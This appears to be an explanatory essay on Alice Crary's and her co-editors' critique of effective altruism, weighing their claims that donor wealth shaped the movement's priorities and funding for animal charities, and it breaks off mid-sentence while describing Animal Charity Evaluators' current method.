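# Alice Crary and the authors of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does on money and priorities in effective altruism

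## Who are these critics, and what are they criticising?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or time, and try to act on the answer. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, has argued against it since 2020. In 2023 she, Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen, all known for work on animal ethics, edited a book of critical essays, *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*. Much of the criticism is about money. Crary argues that EA grew because its message suited wealthy people, and activists in her circle report that EA money has pushed animal charities away from their own aims.

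### The movement and its money

EA took shape at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate to highly effective charities over their careers. Crary's *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) dates the founding to 2009 and the name "effective altruism" to 2011. The name was chosen by vote. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) describes two months of polling and debate that left fifteen options, including "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network".

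The argument behind the movement goes back to 1972, when Peter Singer argued that just as anyone who can pull a drowning toddler out of a shallow pond ought to do it, anyone who can relieve suffering on the other side of the world ought to do so. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, reads this argument as a radical form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its results are. Some effective altruists deny that they need to be consequentialists. Crary leaves that question open and criticises the consequentialist version, which she finds both in how EA's advocates set it out and in how its organisations work.

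In practice the reasoning is a calculation, which an academic reviewer of the book describes in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. Effective altruists list the things a donor could do with the money. For each option, they estimate how much good each possible outcome would contain, multiply that by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. They recommend the option with the highest total, its expected value. In health, the unit of good is often the quality-adjusted life year, equal to one year of life in perfect health.

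Effective altruists first applied this thinking to global poverty and then to animals, especially those in factory farms. A later group applied it to the far future. MacAskill coined the term "longtermism" in 2017 for the view that improving the far future, chiefly by preventing human extinction, is a moral priority (the weak version) or the main one (the strong version). Longtermists worry about existential risks, a term the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for threats of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord published a book defending longtermism in 2020, and MacAskill published another in 2022.

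A made-up example shows why the far future can outweigh everything else. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction, and a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Its expected value is a million lives. The reviewer reports that effective altruists expect about £200,000 to prevent the deaths of fifty children, or £4,000 each, so saving a million children that way would cost £4 billion. But nobody can measure the change in extinction risk or the number of future people. The reviewer doubts that any body of evidence determines a single correct probability in such cases. If the reviewer is right, there is a good deal of room for other influences, possibly including donors, to affect which numbers people choose.

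Most people who give through EA rely on charity evaluators rather than doing these calculations themselves. GiveWell, founded in 2007, covers aid to people alive now, and Animal Charity Evaluators has rated animal groups since 2012. The reviewer puts the movement at about 7,400 active members and the money pledged to it at $46 billion. The second figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2021 estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours. MacAskill's estimate in May 2022 was $30 billion, and both estimates predate the bankruptcy that November of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders.

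The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away over $4 billion. It picks causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much additional money could achieve. Its causes include malaria vaccines, farm animals, American housing policy and, since 2015, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, so the organisation depends less on the couple than it did, though still heavily.

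In the newest commitment, the donors set the amount and pace of giving, and GiveWell chooses which programmes get the money. On November 30, 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including the money for 2026. One grant this year paid for more than 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria. Reid, who works at Coefficient Giving, says the couple increased their giving mainly because they wanted to spend faster.

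### The editors and their texts

Crary has spent most of her career at the New School, which hired her in 2000, and she briefly held a chair at Oxford. The Miami University Humanities Center lists her fields as meta-ethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true), normative ethics and social philosophy.

Adams co-edited *The Feminist Care Tradition in Animal Ethics* (2007) with Josephine Donovan. She writes from the ethics of care, in which moral thought begins with sympathy and attention to particular individuals. Her chapter in the 2023 book discusses Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. Singer told an interviewer in 1999 that this was "probably not the best use" of his money. Adams thinks he was plainly right to spend it, and that his theory kept him from recognising why. The reviewer replies, using the arithmetic above,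 that five years of such care at British prices costs as much as preventing the deaths of fifty children, and that a person who sympathises with all of them has to weigh the mother's care against the children's lives somehow.

Gruen, who edited a reference volume on animal studies in 2018, argues in the 2023 book that effective altruists pursue reform when the world needs revolution.

The book grew out of conversations at an animal law and policy summit in Miami in February 2020. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk she gave to an Oxford audience that June, Crary (2020) recounts that sanctuary managers, vegan educators and other activists at the summit complained that EA-guided giving had cost them funds, or that the threat of losing funds had pushed them into programmes that did not fit their missions. Someone proposed a book of letters to an effective altruist, and the talk came from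 Crary's letter. The talk is mostly philosophy. In the published version, which omits parts of the letter, Crary does not yet claim that EA owes its success to wealth.

Crary made that claim a year later in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. She writes that EA's success comes mainly from its fit with the political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. The 2023 book includes a chapter by her with the same title. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published the same year, Crary (2023) made a parallel charge against longtermism and its rich backers.

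Since then she has turned to AI companies. She lectured on them in Dublin in October 2025 (announced in UCD's *If you’re not outraged about AI, you’re not paying attention*, 2025). In March 2026 she spoke at the Oxford Union for the motion *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (Crary, 2026). Six days later she gave an inaugural lecture at the New School. Public Seminar (2026) printed an excerpt and noted that a longer article would appear in *Philosophy*. In the fullest of these talks, given in Delft on April 17, 2026, she argued that longtermist philosophers give AI companies a moral excuse for the harm the companies do.

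Crary's history of the movement changed. In 2023 she called longtermism "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism", but in Delft she said that "Longtermism comes before not after EA". She traced longtermism to transhumanists, people who hope to transcend the human condition through technology. They shared their ideas on an email list in the 1990s, and Bostrom joined them as a graduate student. She traced EA to blogs of the 2000s about better reasoning, which were meant to produce people smart enough to create and control intelligent machines. The order matters for claims about donors because it affects which ideas were already circulating when the large sums arrived.

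### What the book covers

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* is narrower than its subtitle, *Critical Essays on Effective Altruism*, suggests. It has seventeen chapters by scholars and activists, a foreword by the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan and a coda by the editors. According to Daniel Weltman's chapter-by-chapter review, eleven of the chapters concern animals. Seven of these are entirely about EA's approach to animal charities, and cover factory farming, wildlife conservation, cultured meat, sanctuaries and an escaped goat named Fred. In the other four, contributors draw on animal advocacy to accuse EA of racism or of harm in the global South, or to argue against it from Christian ethics. The last six chapters range more widely, and Weltman finds them stronger on philosophy.

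Longtermism comes up only in chapters 6 and 15 and in the coda. Weltman finds no discussion of EA's aid to people alive today. He says a reader could finish the book believing that nothing is wrong with that part of the movement, and adds that this may be true.

The other reviewer agrees that the book criticises the animal branch, but thinks nearly all of its objections would count equally against the human branch, if they count against either. That is true of the objections in moral theory. If comparing unlike goods on one scale is a mistake, it is a mistake for malaria nets as well as hens. The testimony about money applies less easily to the human branch. A sanctuary manager who lost a grant can tell us what happened in animal advocacy, but little about how GiveWell chose malaria nets or why Open Philanthropy took up AI in 2015.

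### Three different complaints

Critics of EA's priorities may blame its measurements, its donors or the outlook of its experts. All three explanations can be true at once, but each needs different evidence, and writers on the subject often shift between them.

The institutional critique is the complaint about measurement. Economists and political theorists, among them Angus Deaton and Emily Clough in the *Boston Review* in 2015, objected that EA favours small measurable interventions and neglects changing the institutions that cause suffering. An effective altruist can accept much of this without abandoning EA. Jeff Sebo and Singer did so in 2018, in the volume Gruen edited. They agreed that EA had relied too heavily on what it could quantify, and argued that it should also assess social movements, drawing on history and political theory. The critique doesn't depend on who supplies the money,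 since a movement of schoolteachers giving fifty pounds a month could have the same bias.

Crary makes the complaint about donors in two forms. The first is donor steering, in which donors decide which work gets money and organisations change their work to suit. The activists in Miami were describing this, and in 2021 Crary wrote of evaluators "pressuring others to artificially shift their missions". Grant records and charities' own histories could confirm or refute it. The second is donor selection, in which an idea spreads because it suits people with money, although they did not invent it. Crary's sentence about the source of EA's success is a complaint of this kind. It is harder to test, since someone would have to show that rival ideas of equal merit failed because they lacked rich backers. It also doesn't imply bad faith, since it could be true even if Ord and MacAskill sincerely held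 their views before any billionaire had heard of them.

People who trust ranking, modelling and technical knowledge may also favour causes that reward those skills, whoever funds the work. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared EA's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how people in the movement understand and justify their giving. They also observe that scholars have seldom studied EA as a philanthropic practice, despite the attacks on its moral philosophy. Crary's related criticism, that nobody can see what matters morally from a detached, neutral standpoint, doesn't depend on donors' influence either.

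Measurement bias could explain a preference in EA for mosquito nets over political reform. It does much less to explain spending on AI or engineered pandemics, where Coefficient Giving reports that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less illuminating and that it relies more on qualitative comparison.

The blurring starts with the endorsements for the book, which Lucchese (2023) reproduces in *Book Post*. The philosopher Kate Manne lists "technocratic rationalism" among EA's faults, while the writer Timothy Pachirat points to "obscenely rich donors". The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* goes further and merges the two complaints. Its writer reports an allegation that EA is biased towards the status quo and its wealthiest backers, and supports it with Crary's phrase about "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". In Crary's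 article, that phrase comes from a passage on what evaluators' metrics can and cannot detect, which does not mention donors.

Readers may also see Crary's position called "institutional capture". The phrase is not hers, and neither it nor the word "technocratic" occurs in the main text of her 2020 talk, her two *Radical Philosophy* articles or the Delft talk. It also describes her position poorly. "Capture" suggests that outsiders with money took over a body that once had other aims, which is close to what the Miami activists said about animal charities. Crary says that EA itself was congenial to wealth from the start, so it did not need to be captured.

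## Why does Crary think effective altruism owes its success to wealth?

Crary makes her claim about wealth near the end of *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, after arguing that EA's moral theory is mistaken and that people who hold it can't judge efforts at social change. If she is right about that, the movement's growth needs some other explanation. She attributes it to effective altruists' willingness to work within the economy that made their donors rich. The earlier arguments therefore matter to her claim about wealth, and each has drawn replies.

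### Bias towards the measurable

Crary starts from the institutional critique and attributes EA's bias against political work to its measures, which capture the near-term results of single actions. When she debated Singer in July 2024, on Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, he described the kind of test he has in mind: give mosquito nets to a random half of a group of villages, then compare child deaths from malaria in the two halves. Nobody can run such a trial on a campaign for land reform that may take thirty years and may fail. If donors pay only for what passes the test, political work gets too little money. Advocates of the critique add that this weakens the movements that could have ended the causes of the suffering.

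Effective altruists mostly treat this critique as advice on how to do EA better. A consequentialist can judge anything that has consequences, including a law or a social movement, which is why Sebo and Singer could accept the charge of bias and keep their position. Brian Berkey, a professor of business ethics at the Wharton School, argues similarly. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about his paper on the critique, he adds that attempts to change institutions often fail, and compares the donor to a doctor who treats a wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war. The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the same comparison in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He argues that an individual can decide only what she will do, so some people should relieve poverty directly while others work on politics. McMahan does take the economists' version of the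 critique seriously. Economists have evidence that aid can keep discontent low enough for a dictator to survive, and can free the dictator's own money for weapons.

Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, turns the reply into a dilemma. If the evidence suggests that working for systemic change is likely to do more good than buying nets, effective altruists should favor it by their own principles, and otherwise the critics have no grounds for preferring it. Chappell adds that effective altruists don't require trials for everything, since they already spend money on preventing human extinction, whose value nobody can measure in a trial.

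In her 2020 talk, Crary said it was right to credit such replies "with hitting their mark", and in 2021 she called them valid "to some extent". She still objects that they assume a collective attempt to change a society's norms should be judged by its causal effects, but she needs a theory of value to support that objection.

Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, criticises two working assumptions of EA researchers rather than EA's principles: that each extra pound given to a cause does less good than the last, and that there are cheap, easy opportunities to pick first. Political campaigns may not fit these assumptions. Suppose the first £9 million spent on a campaign achieves nothing and the tenth million changes the law. A researcher who asks what one more pound would do today will always turn the campaign down. Chappell expects that large EA grantmakers would fund such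 a campaign if someone showed them compelling evidence for it. This prediction could be checked against their records.

### What a detached observer cannot see

The philosophical critique introduces the theory of value. Consequentialists sometimes say that moral thinking proceeds from "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Bernard Williams made the usual objection in the 1970s, arguing that this viewpoint forces people to discount their own projects and relationships. Effective altruists tend to find the objection self-indulgent. McMahan replies that if people's projects excuse them from saving a stranger, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also excuse them for killing one.

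Crary thinks this exchange misses a stronger objection. She draws on G.E.M. Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked at Oxford during and after the Second World War. Their work made it possible to hold that values are real features of the world that only people with the right sensitivities can notice. If a remark humiliates someone at a meeting, for example, the humiliation is a fact about what happened, but a person with no feel for status and shame could transcribe every word and miss it (the example isn't Crary's). On this view, someone who tries to think about ethics from no standpoint at all loses the ability to recognise what matters. Crary adds that such a person will tend to read their existing moral position into the world.

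Crary then uses Foot to attack the idea of doing "the most good". Effective altruists judge all actions by how good their outcomes are. Foot held that making others better off is the aim of one virtue, benevolence: "We have found this end within morality, forming part of it." Justice is another virtue, whose aim is to give people what they are owed. Suppose an employer owes a worker £4,000 in back pay but could spend the money on mosquito nets instead, preventing one child's death. A consequentialist who favours paying the wages must either find some good in the payment that outweighs the death or admit to choosing the worse result. Crary thinks that if justice requires the payment, it is a mistake to say that paying produces a morally worse result. In her view, there is no total of good outside the virtues to compare, so there is no such thing as the most good.

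This is a serious position in moral philosophy, but it leaves more room for EA than Crary suggests. She accepts that benevolent people can sensibly talk about better and worse states of affairs when they are trying to help. A donor who has paid her debts and now wants to help strangers still has to choose between charities, and comparing benefits is a reasonable way to do it. Chappell defends roughly this form of EA, in which people can meet their special obligations first and then use EA's principles for the part of life they give to helping others. McMahan likewise points out that Singer's 1972 argument relied on a widely shared intuition and did not need utilitarianism.

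It is also unclear who has the trained sensibility. In his review of the book, Chappell rudely suggests that Crary's sensibility lets her perceive that EA funders should give her friends more money. People who claim to see values that others miss can indeed read their own preferences into the world as easily as detached observers can. Crary would presumably answer that people correct one another's perceptions through argument and experience, as they do in judging character. But the article doesn't give a grantmaker with one grant to award any procedure for deciding between two experienced activists who see different things.

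### Singer's mother

Adams's chapter is closer to Williams's objection than to Crary's. Adams describes the effective altruist as a version of "rational economic man". She thinks Singer could have defended paying for his mother's care simply by saying that he cared about her and had a responsibility to help her. In their introduction, the editors list impartiality among EA's central commitments and say that it conflicts with the ethics of care.

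The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who wrote *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, denies that EA needs strict impartiality. A donor who gives extra weight to people nearby may still end up sending money abroad, because the benefit there can be large enough to outweigh that preference. Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, reports his rule of thumb that a pound does a hundred times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one. If that is right, a donor who counts a compatriot's interests ten times as heavily as a foreigner's should still give abroad.

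Singer's case is harder because the person was his mother. Pettigrew puts nursing care in Britain at about £800 a week, or £208,000 over five years. Suppose that better care improved each of those years by half, which equals a gain of two and a half years of healthy life, and that each of the fifty children would have lived another fifty healthy years, a total of 2,500. (The improvement of half and the fifty years per child are invented figures.) Singer would have to weigh his mother's interests more than a thousand times as heavily as each child's for the care to count as the greater good.

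Adams can refuse the calculation on the ground that a duty to a parent can't be weighed against other goods. Pettigrew answers that nearly everyone lets such duties give way at some point. Most people think it permissible to kill one person if that is the only way to save a billion. A rich person in an unequal world faces a milder form of this choice all the time, though most people imagine such choices are rare. Pettigrew claims that Singer's unease about the cost made sense. He doesn't conclude that Singer did wrong, and says that paying for the care was perhaps permissible.

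He also disputes that effective altruists are cold. In his experience, they feel for distant strangers what other people feel for their families. He calls this "the view from everywhere", in contrast to the view from nowhere that Adams attributes to Singer. He adds that an ethics of care can suit the wealthy as well as EA can, because if rich people look after those close to them first, and those people are mostly rich too, the money stays among the rich.

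This doesn't affect Crary's argument, because she says her complaint isn't about how much morality demands. But it weakens the book's broader claim that people must choose between caring and counting.

### Reform or revolution?

Crary calls the third critique composite because it joins the other two. If values are part of the social world, then nobody can describe a society accurately from a neutral standpoint, let alone judge an attempt to change it. She draws on a long dispute in the social sciences over whether researchers can understand human action from outside, and on feminist and anti-racist writers who argue that social arrangements can look free and equal from an elite position but feel quite different to the people under them. If she is right, EA's members keep to simple interventions because their method looks plausible only in those cases, which makes the preference more than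 a habit they could correct.

In the debate Crary gave the example of women campaigning against laws that strip them of family property after a divorce or a husband's death, leaving them in extreme poverty. She doubted that EA could capture the effectiveness of such a campaign. But much of what the campaign achieves seems countable, since a researcher could find out how many widows kept their houses and what happened to their incomes. It is harder to know beforehand whether the campaign will succeed. Gruen pointed out from the audience that a long shot has no evidence of success in advance and may need the money first. Singer had just said that nothing in EA rules out long shots if the possible gain is large enough, and earlier that the movement would support activists trying to transform farming in the global South if someone could show "some prospect of success". These statements are in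 tension, and whether campaigns like this one get funded may depend largely on which one grantmakers follow.

Pettigrew accepts a modest version of the composite critique. He agrees that people in a community often know things about it that outsiders don't, and he thinks effective altruists make too little effort to ask the people they help what they want. GiveWell, however, long championed a charity that simply gives cash to poor families in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda. Pettigrew rejects the stronger idea that belonging to a community can replace evidence about what works there, because the causes of social events are obscure even to the people those events harm.

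Gruen's chapter extends the argument to politics. She draws on a dispute among German socialists around 1900, when Rosa Luxemburg attacked Eduard Bernstein for giving up on revolution in favour of gradual reform. She argues that effective altruists are on Bernstein's side because they relieve suffering within a system that keeps producing it, and help that system last. She quotes MacAskill's remark that the EA community is unlikely to focus on correcting an injustice when something else would do more good overall, and takes it as proof that EA cannot see injustice as bad. As Chappell objects, that doesn't follow, because a person can think injustice is bad without thinking it always comes first.

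Pettigrew's reply to Gruen is more interesting because he thinks EA's own reasoning might support her. Revolutionaries, like longtermists, recommend spending money on a small chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose a donor could spend £4 million on nets and prevent a thousand deaths, or spend it on a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a political transformation that would prevent fifty million. The second option would prevent five thousand deaths in expectation, so an effective altruist should choose it. If the second option were also equally likely to cause a famine that killed fifty million, the expected gain would be zero. Revolutions do sometimes go that badly, but Pettigrew notes that a very long human future might also turn out terribly.

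The choice therefore depends on the probabilities, and he thinks reformers and revolutionaries can both rationally hold their estimates given the available evidence. He suggests that effective altruists study communes and other small-scale experiments to get more evidence. Chappell agrees that EA's principles allow a bet on radical politics, but thinks it a bad bet. So the dispute is more about why EA's members assign revolution such low odds than about whether EA can consider it.

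### The charge of moral corruption

Crary argues that EA rests on a mistaken idea of morality, then asks what makes it attractive. Effective altruists use the language of economic efficiency. Singer dismisses attacks on global capitalism, and he and MacAskill have encouraged "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate more. Singer has also called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett "the greatest effective altruists in human history". Crary concludes from this that EA owes its success "largely to its eagerness and ability to work within existing political-economic systems".

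She calls this moral corruption, in a technical sense she takes from Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change. Corruption in this sense affects how people talk and think, and keeps them from seeing a problem properly. It sets in when people take part in the institutions behind an urgent harm and would have to give up a lot to respond honestly. They can fall into it in good faith. Crary explains the charge in an endnote to the 2021 article, though Chappell complains that she asserts it without explanation.

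Crary thinks effective altruists fail to see where their donors' money came from. She cites ecological Marxists and feminist theorists who argue that wealth in the global North depends on treating nature, women's unpaid work and the labour of marginalised people as free resources. If they are right, a donor who relieves poverty with profits from that system is partly repairing damage the system caused. But Crary refers to this literature without defending it, and her charge holds only if it is true. An economist who thinks markets have done more than anything else to reduce poverty would see no corruption in working within them.

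Her evidence about earning to give is also out of date. MacAskill once argued that someone thinking of working at a bank could disregard the harm it did, because another person would take the job and do the same harm. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 he had backed away from this argument and no longer recommended jobs in the parts of banking he considered harmful. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, was recommending hedge-fund trading, consulting and technology start-ups instead, which would be unlikely to reassure Crary. In 2024 Singer called earning to give one idea about careers among many, and said that effective altruists should perhaps talk about it more cautiously. Srinivasan also observes that the practice has no fixed politics, giving the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked at a mill in Manchester to support Marx while he wrote *Capital*.

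The praise of Gates and Buffett doesn't show as much as Crary wants it to. In a 2021 interview that she quotes, Singer said it was merely realistic to expect that billionaires will continue to exist, and that it is better to have ones who give most of their money away thoughtfully. Someone could believe this and also want to tax billionaires heavily. But the remark does support Crary's narrower complaint that leading effective altruists start from the present distribution of wealth and rarely ask how it arose.

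### Did wealth cause the success?

Crary's 2021 article discusses both donor steering and donor selection, but she supports them with different evidence. She discusses steering in the opening paragraphs and last endnote, where she relies on what the activists in Miami told her. Her explanation of EA's success is a claim about selection, which she supports mostly by arguing that what effective altruists say matches what rich people would like to hear.

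The fact that EA suits rich donors is a reason to suspect that they
 funded it for that reason, but it falls well short of showing that they did. Universities, opera houses and hospitals also suit rich donors, and put their names on buildings. Crary would need to show that EA suited donors better than these rivals did, and that they gave to it for that reason. In the article, she doesn't interview donors, explain when large gifts arrived and what had happened to the movement by then, or compare EA with a similar movement that lacked rich donors. Singer offered a competing explanation in the debate, which was that EA gave donors something new because no organisation before GiveWell rated charities by the effect they had.

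Whether the tastes of billionaires explain effective altruism's success also depends on what counts as success. According to Srinivasan, members of Giving What We Can had pledged more than $400 million by 2015, much of it from young philosophers promising part of their future salaries. Billionaires' tastes can't explain those pledges, though they might explain why the sums later grew so much larger.

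Srinivasan points out that Singer's drowning-child argument left rich people little excuse for buying luxuries, while EA turned it into an invitation to give ten per cent of one's income and feel good about it. Crary doesn't use this contrast, but it may be the best evidence for selection in this literature, because the gentler message is the one that spread. However, that message would have appealed to teachers as well as billionaires, so its spread shows that comfortable people prefer undemanding moral advice, but not that large donors did the selecting.

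The EA Forum post *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism* goes too far the other way. It argues that supporting the status quo can't be what brings in money, since Americans spend far more on a single year's elections than effective altruists ever spend. Election spending does show that people will pay for politics, but most of it goes to parties that intend to leave the economic system in place, and Crary is talking about efforts to change it.

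Srinivasan and Crary have made this claim with varying strength. Srinivasan wrote in 2015 that the comfort EA gives to people who like the status quo "may in part account for" its success. Crary made the claim much more strongly in 2021, using the words "primarily" and "largely". In the 2024 debate she said that EA reinforces the status quo because it rarely recommends social change, and that this "partly explains its success in attracting funds". That version is easier to believe and allows for Singer's explanation too. When the moderator asked whether the problem was EA's traction with powerful people, she answered, "No, I wouldn't put it like that," and turned to animal advocacy, where a couple of funders can change a whole field. At the Oxford Union in March 2026, Crary proposed a more specific mechanism, saying that EA lets very rich people repair their reputations and congratulate themselves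 on their altruism. She gave no examples of donors who chose EA for that reason.

Even if EA spread because it flattered rich donors, its principles could still be true. McMahan complained in 2016 that philosophers' objections to EA were at least as much about the people as about the arguments, and an objection based only on where the money came from would deserve that complaint. Crary avoids it by arguing first that the theory is wrong and only then asking why it spread. An idea's origin can also properly affect how far to trust it. If someone cites EA's growth as a sign that its reasoning is sound, evidence that it grew because it flattered donors removes that support. Origin also matters for estimates too uncertain to check, where a reader has to rely on the judgement of whoever made them.

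Part of Crary's charge of corruption survives if a reader rejects her account of value. Someone can think that benefits are comparable, and that "the most good" makes sense, and still believe that effective altruists neglect politics and avoid asking how their donors got rich. That charge rests on the institutional critique, which the philosophy blog Leiter Reports called "the really decisive one", and on the economic claims that Crary takes from others. Her explanation of EA's success depends more on her account of value, because she looks to wealth after, she thinks, ruling out the quality of the theory. If the theory is sound, or even just reasonable advice on how to give money away, then people may have joined because the arguments persuaded them, and she has no grounds for saying that the movement's success is primarily due to its fit with existing institutions.

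## What does the book show about money in animal advocacy?

Crary's general claim about wealth rests mostly on how well EA's message suits rich people, but on animal advocacy she and her co-editors can cite activists who say that EA money changed their work. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary describes charity evaluators as "king-makers" who rate a few animal groups as effective. Donors then move money to those groups, and other groups lose funding or change their missions to score better. She adds that many advocates mute their objections because they are afraid of alienating funders. That makes the claim hard to check, since charities with no objections and charities afraid to voice them both stay quiet.

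### The 2019 ratings

Crary supports the charge by counting the groups that Animal Charity Evaluators rated highly in 2019. Nine received one of its top two ratings. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals, and the ninth, Faunalytics, does research for other advocates. Six of the eight mainly sought better conditions for animals within industrial farming. Crary credits the other two with aiming at structural change: the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for conventional meat, and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, a Brazilian vegetarian society.

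The evaluator had published its reasons. By its figures, 3,400 farm animals die for every dog or cat that shelters put down, yet groups working on industrial farming receive a small fraction of donations to animal causes. It was also more confident in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in estimates of the long-term effects of efforts to change the whole system.

The 3,400 figure is a good reason to leave out dog shelters, but it has no bearing on the choice between reforming farms and replacing them. That choice depends on the point about confidence. Suppose a reform is certain to help a million hens, while a political campaign might help a hundred million. The campaign is the better bet if its chance of success is above one per cent. If nobody can say whether the chance is five per cent or a tenth of one per cent, the ratings alone don't show whether an evaluator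 who picks the reform is making a sensible judgement or showing the bias towards the measurable that Crary complains of.

The count doesn't involve donors' wishes either. In *How We Evaluate Charities*, which is more relevant here, Animal Charity Evaluators explains that it uses the money it directs to recommended charities as a measure of its own impact. That gives it some reason to recommend charities that donors already like. Whether it has done so would be worth investigating, but Crary's count doesn't show that it has.

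### What the activists report

The most concrete chapters are about food. Brenda Sanders writes about vegan outreach in Black communities in the United States, and Simone de Lima writes about Brazil. Both doubt that "fake meat", which EA funders have backed heavily, will change what the people around them eat. As Pettigrew summarises their cases, the products cost too much for low-income families, and the supermarkets that sell them are hard to reach from poor Black neighbourhoods or from areas outside Brazil's cities. Their evidence is testimony, but an outsider could check much of it by comparing prices and mapping the shops.

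De Lima also distrusts the meat and fast-food companies that launch plant-based burgers. In her view, they are adding a product line while their allies in Congress work to dismantle environmental and animal protection laws. She objects to advocates who count such launches as victories and even certify the products as vegan.

Sanders makes the stronger claim that only people who know how activism works in Black communities can judge whether it is effective there. Weltman replies that Sanders never makes clear how effective she thinks her own outreach is. Readers therefore can't tell whether Sanders rejects the evaluators' standard or believes she meets it.

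Pettigrew calls both chapters illuminating and uses them as examples of the local knowledge that effective altruists could learn from. But he points out that local people may not share the advocates' aims. Workers in Brazil's factory farming industry, some of whom got frostbite on the job and weren't properly treated, probably want better conditions but may not want the industry to disappear. Many meat-eaters don't want to go vegan. Animal advocates of every kind, including Sanders and de Lima, are trying to change people's attitudes, so none of them can simply defer to the community.

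Andrew deCoriolis and four co-authors describe how a standard EA strategy may backfire in India. Animal groups direct city shoppers who want kinder eggs to cage-free eggs from factory farms, which are only slightly better for the hens than ordinary factory eggs. Eggs from hens that roam freely all their lives are far better, and traditional farms in India still produce them, but the campaign doesn't mention them. Moving hens out of cages is a gain in a country where nearly all of them already live in factory farms, but in India the same campaign could lead well-meaning customers to buy from factory farms instead of traditional ones. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to learn what buyers of cage-free eggs in India used to buy.

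Elan Abrell criticises cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, and Michele Simon criticises alternative proteins more widely. Weltman describes both chapters as largely empirical attacks on these products, on cooperation with meat companies, and on the Good Food Institute in particular. Crary lists the institute as one of two groups working for structural change, but these two contributors to her book disagree. If they are right, seven of the eight farmed-animal groups were leaving the system in place. That would strengthen her complaint, but it also shows how much her count depends on who classifies the groups.

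The book's figures are sometimes weak evidence. One contributor notes that consumption of animal products kept rising while EA funders gave over $144 million to animal causes, and concludes that EA doesn't work. But consumption might have risen faster without the money, and much of it went to improving conditions on farms, which wouldn't reduce consumption.

In one of the sanctuary chapters, Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025), a Turkish group that campaigns against cages improves conditions for about three hens per dollar. At that rate, $600,000 would help about 1.8 million hens. Someone who still prefers to help Esther needs a reason that doesn't depend on how many animals the money helps, and the ethics of care is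 supposed to supply one.

### Losses and gains

Chappell mainly objects that the book contains very little evidence or argument. He also objects that it records what activists lost without weighing this against what others gained. When an evaluator moves money from a sanctuary to a campaign for hens, the sanctuary's staff have a grievance whether or not the campaign was the better use of the money. He argues that we should expect a book like this if EA were doing everything right.

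He is right about testimony from people who lost grants, which would sound much the same in either case. But the activists in Miami also said that groups took on programmes that didn't suit them to stay fundable. If a charity does this and runs the programme badly, the donor's money achieves less, and an effective altruist should care about that too. The case from India doesn't depend on activists' losses either. Chappell calls that chapter by far the most constructive in the book and expects effective altruists to welcome such evidence.

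In his chapter, Matthew Halteman asks EA to fund Black vegan advocacy, higher education and religious communities alongside its technological long shots. Chappell quoted him as asserting that it is morally ill-advised to spend tens of millions on those long shots while neglecting present injustice, and accused him of offering no argument. Halteman answered that his sentence began with "One might object that", and that he had just discussed the interests of future generations and granted that some of this spending was wise. Chappell apologised for the mistake and cut the passage. Another reader then pointed out that Halteman goes on to support the objection in his own voice for several paragraphs. Halteman cheerfully admitted he was a little confused about what he had been trying to do, and said he wanted EA's money and grassroots advocacy to benefit each other.

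Weltman finds a similar uncertainty in several other chapters. Abrell and Simon argue that alternative proteins don't work, but he can't tell whether they also reject EA's principle that donors should prefer methods that work. If they don't, an effective altruist could accept their whole case. In the chapters on Esther and on Fred the goat, the argument is sometimes that helping such animals is more effective than evaluators realise and sometimes that effectiveness is the wrong test. The first claim gives evaluators a reason to redo their calculations. It becomes evidence of donor steering only if they refuse because of what donors want.

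### How the evaluator chooses now

Animal Charity Evaluators has changed its method since Crary's count. It dropped the two tiers and now gives a single "recommended" status, which lasts two years. Charities apply in the spring. Staff screen them with the help of a model that scores:

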